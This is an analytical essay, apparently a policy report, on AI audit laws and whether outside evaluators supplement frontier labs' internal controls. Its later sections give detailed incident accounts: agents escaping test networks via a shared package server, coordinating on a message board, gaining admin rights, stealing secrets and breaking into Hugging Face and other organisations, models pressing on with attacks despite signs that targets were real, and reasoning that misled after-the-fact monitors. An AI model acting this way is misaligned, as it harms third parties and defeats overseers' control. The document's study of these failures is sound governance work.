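Illinois, California and New York now have similar laws on the most advanced AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine expects them to work as a national standard because developers operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the Illinois law includes a yearly audit, which applies to companies that develop the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year.

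The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded final passage, prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls in detail and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which are the developer's published plans for handling catastrophic risk. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

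Hiring an auditor fulfils a developer's duty to get an audit but none of its other duties, even if the audit finds no problems. The penalty clause lists failing to get an audit and failing to follow one's own framework as separate violations, and it makes no exception for a company whose auditor was satisfied. Under another clause, the Act's duties add to those under other laws, do not relieve anyone of those other duties and do not limit existing remedies.

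An audit might still help the company defend its public statements. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer accused of misleading the public could cite a favourable audit as its reason for believing what it had said, though no court has interpreted the clause.

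The other is a provision for avoiding duplicate rules. A developer can comply with Illinois law by meeting designated federal requirements, but state officials may designate them only if they are substantially equivalent and include independent third-party audits. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standard violates the Illinois Act. So a developer can meet federal duties instead of the state's, but an audit alone doesn't satisfy the law.

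The duties are not heavy, however. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would cost the smallest company covered by the Act at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The Act also concerns a narrow class of disasters, in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries and no reported loss on that scale, the victim would have to rely mainly on ordinary law.

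#### California

California came closer to the arrangement that critics fear, then abandoned it. According to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, an earlier version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a presumption of reasonable care in civil lawsuits. A person suing over harm normally has to show that the company was careless. Under the presumption, certification would have counted as proof of care unless the injured person could rebut it, so an outside body's approval would have directly reduced the developer's liability.

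The version that the governor signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no such protection. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one to develop or sell an AI system, and ignoring a standard set under the law does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm, the fact that an audit took place under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

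The audit can therefore still help a developer in court, since a judge or jury may take it as a sign of care, but it cannot settle the matter. The clause also does not limit this evidence to the defence, so an injured party could use an audit that found serious weaknesses.

AB 1405, signed on the same day according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), concerns auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the 2025 version as a bill to enrol AI auditors with the state and set minimum standards for audits done under state law. A March 2026 version would have forbidden conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosures and created a process for handling reports of misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary that no editor had yet reviewed. Such rules make auditors answerable for their audits but give developers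 no reason to claim that they are themselves answerable for less.

#### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor, so a favourable audit cannot fulfil any of its requirements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Act and the Illinois law expressly bar private lawsuits for violations, while California's SB 53 leaves civil penalties to the attorney general without an equally explicit bar. If an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company could not sue under the New York or Illinois law and would have to rely on older law, such as negligence.

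A company that signs the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act but, according to the code's stated objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The legal duties stay with the company that provides the model, whoever evaluated it. California's position is similar, although its clause concerns lawsuits over harm, while the European caveat concerns regulators.

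#### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The proposed FRONTIER Act, which Freedman and Hadfield support, would require embedded evaluators. It would also create licensed verifiers outside the laboratories to judge whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That goes further than checking whether the company follows its own plan.

Freedman and Hadfield do not mention any legal protection for companies that pass. Any final text would be worth checking for one, because Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813, and an early version of that bill contained such a protection.

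The California committee's analysis describes a related federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would require large developers to retain a licensed verifier twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the Attorney General and suspend verifiers who broke the rules. A verifier's finding could therefore lead to legal enforcement, which no voluntary arrangement provides.

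The White House accord is voluntary. It created no legal duty that an outside auditor's approval could discharge, and a company that broke its promise to have an outside auditor would not, by that act alone, break any law. The signatories did not present the auditor as a replacement for the accord's internal layers.

### What courts have not yet decided

Under current American law, audits do not relieve laboratories of legal responsibility. Legislators could change this with a few sentences, as California's abandoned proposal for a presumption of care shows.

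Much will depend on how courts treat an audit in an ordinary negligence case. A laboratory could offer a clean report as evidence of care, and the injured party could answer that the auditor never examined the test network where the problem began. If the auditor did examine it and recommended repairs that the laboratory put off, the report would help the injured party. Illinois requires developers to keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the document should exist. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by state officials from public records requests but does not settle whether a court could order a developer to produce its own.

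Auditors may become liable too. The business groups that wrote about AB 1405 wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. If courts let victims of an AI incident sue the auditor as well as the laboratory, the laboratory might pay a smaller share of the damages while owing the same duty. Private contracts could have a similar effect, because a laboratory and its evaluator can agree on who reimburses whom. Victims may be better off if they can collect from two companies, but the laboratory would have somewhat less to lose from a weak firewall.

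Insurance could shift the cost further. Freedman and Hadfield hope independent verification will allow a market in insurance against catastrophic AI risk, because insurers find it hard to offer such cover without information they trust. Laboratories would have a reason to improve their controls if insurers charged more for bad ones, but if insurers accepted any favourable audit and charged everyone the same, laboratories could pay a fixed fee for risks they could have reduced.

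California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents will probably leave the question of audits open. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors about four months after that attack. The state has not yet designated any auditors under SB 813, so the company has no audit under that law to present in court.

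## The argument that outside assurance adds to internal controls

Supporters of outside assurance rarely dispute that a laboratory must secure its own test networks and answer for the damage if it fails to. They argue that even a laboratory with good controls lacks some things that only an outsider can supply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. It came out in January, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more work if laboratories followed the paper's advice.

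### What would count as an audit

Under the paper's definition, auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and judge the company's practices against standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information." Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although a few early reviews came close to its most basic form. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and they spent far more time on models than on how companies were run.

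The auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Including information security partly answers critics who want the basics first, because a full audit would cover access limits and stolen passwords as well as the information a model contains.

The paper also recommends that auditors judge the company as a whole. An accurate audit of one product can still give a misleading picture of the company, for example when the public product has strong protections but an internal model runs with wider permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, which an audit of OpenAI's public products alone would not have covered. An audit can also become outdated if engineers change a setting the week after it ends.

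The paper says that auditing "complements internal safety practices and external regulation — it doesn't replace them." It adds that auditing needs meaningful standards to check against and strong incentives for companies to meet them. The Illinois law doesn't fully provide either, since it lets companies write the plan and ignore the recommendations.

The Frontier Model Forum takes a narrower view. With the phrase "complement and support", it treats the developer's own assessment as the main one, and it does not commit any developer to hiring an outsider. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want every developer of the most advanced AI to undergo at least a basic audit.

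### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors who both report finding no serious problem can mean very different things, depending on what they were able to examine. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read the reasoning it writes before answering, and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. To learn about the company, the auditor reads an organisation chart and written statements and interviews a few key staff, taking most of what they say at face value. After three weeks, the auditor could report finding no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but could not say whether staff follow the written procedures. The paper counts METR's review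 of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

A level 2 audit takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. Auditors see samples of training and testing logs, records of release decisions and past incidents, and some of the model's internal workings. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then report that they reproduced the company's test results and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. They still have to assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them.

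A level 3 auditor stays for years, has full access to every model and may examine any system, process or decision. Automated monitoring looks for important changes, and earlier conclusions lapse when one occurs. Someone other than the laboratory has to pay the auditor. This auditor could report that the laboratory had done no undisclosed training above an agreed size. A compromised monitoring system, or collusion between several parties, could still defeat the audit.

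Level 4 is for cases where the laboratory may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, special logs reveal any tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. The auditors could confirm that the laboratory had kept to an agreed restriction even if it had tried to evade the restriction. The paper takes this standard from arms control and suggests that a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it.

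| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain, and its later dates assume heavy investment soon. It recommends that developers start at level 1 and that the few leading developers soon move up to level 2. METR's team at Anthropic does not exactly match any level. It has ongoing access, as a level 3 auditor would, but Anthropic has excluded a few categories of information that a level 3 auditor could see.

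The levels also support a good argument that audits and internal controls are complements, though the paper does not put it this way. From level 2 upwards, auditors depend heavily on records that internal controls produce, so they would have little to sample if a laboratory cut back on logging. A laboratory with good logs would also get more out of them if somebody with no stake in the launch read them too. This argument is much weaker at level 1, where an auditor mostly queries a model and can complete the assessment even if the company's logs are terrible. Most outside assessment in early 2026 was at that level or below, so a laboratory could have collected favourable reports without improving its controls.

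### What a laboratory cannot supply for itself

A developer's own testers know when the company hopes to release a model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, which an outsider is better placed to resist. But outsiders face pressure too. Many depend on the laboratory's goodwill for access, and some depend on the laboratory for money. Even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may fear that it will lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable.

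The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is meant to limit these pressures. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control, and laboratories should neither own them nor do other significant business with them. Accenture would have trouble meeting that last condition because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. The letter calls for each laboratory to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

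Having several evaluators also helps with blind spots. Colleagues who work closely together can share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves, while an outsider who has worked with several laboratories can notice that one lacks a safeguard the others have. As evidence that outside testing is useful, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the American and British government institutes, which identified problems that developers then fixed before release. These cases show that outside findings can lead to repairs, but the developers' own staff might have found the same problems.

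Some supporters have doubts about the tests themselves. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, particularly when several agents work together. Her doubts also apply to in-house tests, so they give a laboratory no reason to rely on its own results instead. They do count against relaxing controls after a good result, whoever ran the test.

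Outsiders have a clearer advantage in credibility. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Longer reports would not solve this, because readers cannot see what the company left out.

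METR's November report on Anthropic shows both the advantage of outside assurance and a limit to it. METR used internal data and staff interviews to conclude that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions but accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The public therefore has METR's conclusions as well as Anthropic's own account, but cannot check all of METR's reasoning.

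Outside assurance also affects competition between laboratories. If nobody can check claims about safety, a careless laboratory can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. Brundage and colleagues think audits would let customers tell the two apart. This works best if most laboratories take part, since otherwise those that volunteer bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

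### Evaluators who stay

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators mainly so that rival laboratories could trust each other's promises. He wants laboratories to limit how fast they improve their models' capabilities, so that safety work has time to catch up. A laboratory that slows down loses ground to any rival that only pretends to, and it is hard to tell from outside which laboratories are pretending. He therefore calls embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying any such commitment. A laboratory's own firewalls and tests, however good, cannot provide this verification, because its competitors have no reason to take its word.

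Embedded evaluators would also check whether a laboratory's promised controls exist. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. For example, if a laboratory says that a monitor reads every command its agents run during hacking tests, a visitor who stays for a week can read the policy and perhaps watch a demonstration, while an embedded evaluator with a staff login can pick a recent test and look for the monitor's records.

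Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the procedures around it, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. Apollo concludes that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

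Apollo's argument is convincing about the older kind of testing, but it does not show that an embedded evaluator would have caught the incident. The evaluator would have had to be looking at the right test environment at the right time, among everything else going on at OpenAI. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

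Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who doubts that a small team could look in enough places. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said of METR's team. Large banks, he said, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. In his experience of large security audits, two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. He would still rather have METR there than not.

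Krell's objection would be decisive if Anthropic planned to let METR take over its security reviews. It matters much less if METR's work is added to those reviews. If six people find two open routes out of a test network and Anthropic closes both, the network is more secure, as long as nobody else stops looking for other routes.

Amodei describes the evaluators as an addition, "part of a broader push to redouble efforts" on safety and alignment. His other proposals are consistent with this. According to The Decoder, he called earlier in the year for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. His November outline for legislation keeps the duty to assess risks separate from audits and embedded evaluators, and includes all three. These proposals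 don't show how Anthropic's managers will divide their time once the evaluators have settled in.

### An auditor inside the company

A laboratory can get some of these benefits from an internal audit unit, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a unit might do at an AI laboratory.

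A chief audit executive would rank the company's risks and propose which systems and procedures to review in the coming months. The board would approve this plan and receive the findings, so if the auditors discovered that a test network was open to the internet, the manager responsible for it would have little chance of suppressing the report.

The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it and the laboratory's governance. They would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's real behavior and whether its filters hold up under attack. In the surrounding systems, they would check access limits, logging, monitoring, incident response and the protection of the model's weights. For governance, they would look at who can stop a release and how a warning reaches the board. Findings about the model go out of date fastest and need the scarcest specialists. Checks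 on the surrounding systems stay valid for longer and use ordinary computing and security auditing skills, according to Gomez and colleagues.

This partly meets the demand that basic security come first. An internal auditor who tests firewalls and logs works on what Khlaaf and Haldar say OpenAI neglected, and does not have to compete with evaluators for experts on how models reason. The laboratory would still have to act on the findings, but its board, unlike METR, can order managers to make repairs.

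Internal audit also answers part of the complaint about outsourced responsibility, because those who look for a weakness, those who hear about it and those who must fix it all belong to the same company. If an agent escapes after the board has been warned, the board can hardly blame an outside expert for failing to raise the alarm. The company also can't use a respected outside assessor's name in its publicity.

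One difficulty is keeping pace with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would fall behind by about three releases. More frequent audits would stay current but take up more of the development and safety teams' time. Independence is another problem, especially at a young company dominated by its founders. Reporting to the board does little to protect an auditor if the board defers to the chief executive.

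Customers and rivals also have little reason to trust a report by the company's own employees. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal auditors are somewhat independent of product teams, but not enough to provide credible assurance on their own. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The company could then keep its most sensitive material, such as security details, among its own staff and show outsiders the rest. The company could also outsource the whole audit function, which would make the auditors more independent but expose more secrets.

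Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as an addition to external evaluation. At the end of 2025, they found little evidence that any assurance at laboratories covered the laboratories' wider organisational controls. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who carries it out.

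### How replacement could happen without anyone proposing it

None of the main participants in this dispute argues, at least in principle, that outside evaluators can replace a laboratory's own controls, so critics who attack that position are not answering their opponents. But supporters cannot settle the matter by saying that audits complement internal controls, because a laboratory may come to rely on its evaluators instead of its own controls without deciding to.

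A manager with a launch date might postpone an internal review because METR will examine the model anyway. The security team and the evaluators might each assume that the other has checked the test network. A board that reads a favourable level 1 report might take it to cover systems the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less.

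Some of the benefits that supporters advertise could also encourage a laboratory to rely too much on audits. Brundage and colleagues tell laboratories that audits can win over cautious customers and may provide supporting evidence in court. Those are good reasons to buy an audit, but a laboratory that buys one mainly for those reasons will want the cheapest report that customers and judges accept. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they propose a body to inspect the auditors.

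Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a laboratory's decisions. It proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. A specific claim, such as that no agent under test can reach the internet, would at least show everyone which control the evaluator had checked, and the laboratory would still be responsible for making the claim true.

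## What failed in the 2026 incidents, and who noticed

In the instructions for its hacking tests, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. This was false for at least one test in January 2026, in which the model broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic did not find out until August.

The 2026 incidents can help settle whether ordinary security failed, as critics of outside assurance say, or something harder to get right. They also show who noticed, whether the laboratory, an outsider, or the organisation whose computers an agent had entered. No outside evaluator raised the alarm about a laboratory's failure in the cases with a detailed public account, so supporters of outside evaluators lack what would be their best evidence.

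Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the known cases are not a fair sample because unnoticed failures go unreported and many smaller ones get little attention. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies.

Irregular, which appears several times in the table, is an outside firm that builds hacking tests for laboratories and helps to run them.

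| Incident | Dates and scale | What failed | Who noticed, and when | Role of outside assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, before the attack on Hugging Face | From 26 May; repeated internet access | Network isolation, then the response to warnings | OpenAI staff, around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July | None in OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July; about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, 700 joined the attack | Isolation of OpenAI's own test environment, through a previously unknown flaw | Hugging Face within about two days; OpenAI on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards |
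| Anthropic's models, three incidents | From April; six runs, three organisations | A test environment built by Irregular was open to the internet | Anthropic on 24 July, up to about three months later | Irregular supplied the tests; Anthropic brought in METR afterwards |
| Anthropic's model, fourth incident | January; one run | As above | Anthropic in August, about seven months later | Anthropic found it while preparing records for METR |
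| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at UK AISI | Reported 4 August | Limits on what the model did online; the internet access was deliberate | UK AISI reported its own incident | UK AISI was the outside tester |
| Meta and Google | 2026 | Misconfigured test environments open to the internet | Each company traced the cause of its own incident | Meta blamed Irregular |

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

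The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking the hacking test ExploitGym without a direct internet connection. They could still install software from a shared server on OpenAI's network, and that server became their main way out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when staff saw signs of this before the attack.

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent that could not reach files it needed tried unsuccessfully to get online through the server. A few days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden connections.

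On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before.

The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator-level account and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, built a replacement server and closed the flaw the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the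 internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June alarm is the most damaging to OpenAI because monitoring worked, staff looked at the alert and identified the right test, and they could have stopped the run without having to guess at an unknown flaw. The staff on call may have thought the traffic harmless because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, but for the same reason, knowing that it came from such a test couldn't show that it was harmless.

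The agents also exploited ordinary weaknesses in the research network, in addition to previously unknown ones. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for the package server, so an agent could take part in the message board without breaking into anything. On 19 July agents got further into OpenAI's own network through a publicly known flaw in one machine's operating system. Others found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read. OpenAI says its agents' attacks on its own infrastructure, which include these last two, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

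OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents on 19 July. Its monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03, but responders did not begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud systems. The alarm could have limited the damage only if a person or program had been ready to halt the tests within minutes.

The test gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing or repairing them would have left fewer agents with a reason to attack the network, though the network would still have been insecure.

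### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI

On 11 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of those systems to having administrator-level access in several. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, and they copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face shut the intruder out on 13 July, about two days after the break-in. It told the police and published an account on 16 July, while it still didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did know that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

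OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later, while dealing with the alarm of 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its evidence also included the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

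Hugging Face, the victim, caught the attack, and its logs helped the laboratory recognise the agents as its own. No outside evaluator helped with either. The agents got in through weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, but its logging and response were good enough to reveal the intrusion and end it.

Other victims might not do as well, especially against an intruder that breaks nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder that only looks around may leave no sign outside the logs, unlike one that encrypts files or takes down a website.

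### Anthropic's incidents in Irregular's test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and started contacting the three affected organisations. The two it could reach had not detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

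The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
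- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of these models had to break out of the test environment, because the misunderstanding with Irregular had left it connected to the internet. The models used basic techniques, which worked because the victims had weak passwords or services that required no login. The registry's ordinary automatic checks removed the malicious software, even though no one knew an AI model had written it.

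Anthropic thinks the companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time. Both companies could also have read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to work.

Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in April, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For the tests in question, the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic says that the security of its internal systems played no part in the incidents. That is true in the narrow sense that the open connection was in another company's environment, but Anthropic was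 still responsible for checking where its models would run.

#### The case that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did) that also came from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. The transcripts included the January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

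Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic discovered the January incident itself, but it did so because METR was coming. This is the best evidence in the incident record for Apollo Research's prediction that laboratories take more care when they expect an outsider to look. It is one case, and Anthropic might eventually have found the missing transcripts without METR, but the first search had ended and the company had already published its results.

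#### Irregular as an extra point of failure

Anthropic says it uses outside partners because they assess its models independently and offer more varied tests than it could build alone. In these cases, the arrangement also created a handover between two companies, and neither noticed for months that the handover had gone wrong. Meta's complaint about Irregular suggests that Anthropic's case was not an isolated mix-up, although Meta had an interest in blaming a contractor.

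Tests inside a laboratory can go wrong in the same way. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent in-house tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. This does not show that in-house testing is safer, even though the record looks better than that of the tests Irregular built. Anthropic gives no comparable count of in-house runs, and hacking tests are more likely than most to produce an attack.

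Irregular has been conducting its own investigation. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach to security when a laboratory uses an outside tester, whatever a court might decide about damages, because only the laboratory can refuse to hand over a model until somebody has checked the environment.

### When the internet access was deliberate

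On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the incident does not fit the pattern of a badly sealed environment.

Testers give models internet access because a model may behave differently on a network of invented companies, and because some skills are hard to measure without real websites. But once a model is supposed to be online, the tester can't use a firewall that blocks everything. The tester has to specify which systems the model may access, monitor whether it stays within those limits, and stop it quickly if it doesn't. In this case, the model went outside those limits.

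The institute ran the test that went wrong, and it is the kind of body that supporters of outside assurance want more of. Each outside tester that receives a model without safeguards adds a place from which the model can escape, so laboratories that invite more testers need to inspect more test environments. However, the institute itself reported the incident, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

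### How far ordinary security would have helped

The critics are right about the incidents in Irregular's environment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An engineer could have found the problem by trying to open a website from the test machine. Meta and Google say they had the same kind of problem.

Even here, the model's conduct affected how much harm an open connection did. Only six of the 141,006 runs ended in one of the three break-ins, although Anthropic does not say how many of the others had an open connection. Its explanation of those six has also changed. In July the company said its models had attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had decided that it had been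 too quick to accept what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

To test those beliefs, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model read the evidence with a bias towards whatever let it continue, and was reckless in pursuing its task. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model that stopped on its own as a reason for cautious optimism, but that model continued the attack in most of the repeated runs.

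In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were still willing to do so roughly 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

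Anthropic tested several monitors on the old records. Those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning made a persuasive case that no real system was at risk. This supports the case for plain controls, such as a rule that raises an alarm at any outside connection, however plausible the model's explanation.

OpenAI's case supports a weaker version of the critics' claim. OpenAI reports several previously unknown flaws in the same server, so no one can be sure that closing one route would have stopped the agents. It is much easier to argue that ordinary incident response would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If staff had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, or kept it closed after 5 July until they understood what the agents were doing, those agents would not have been running on 11 July. This argument relies less on hindsight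 than most of its kind, because the alarms had already gone off.

OpenAI partly agrees. It says in its report that least privilege, separation of networks and strong authentication remain as vital as ever, and that a company should never assume that any single control is fully robust. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may well be true, but people received the June alarm two weeks before the attack and let the test continue.

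The attacking model's history also makes it hard to separate security from alignment as neatly as some critics do. The internal research model behind most of the attack was trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and get online through the server. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the model increasingly probed systems outside its task. It was sometimes rewarded for results it got that way, which taught it to do so again. Better isolation in May would have kept agents off the internet during training, and it might also have produced a model less inclined to attack in July.

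### What the outside investigators added

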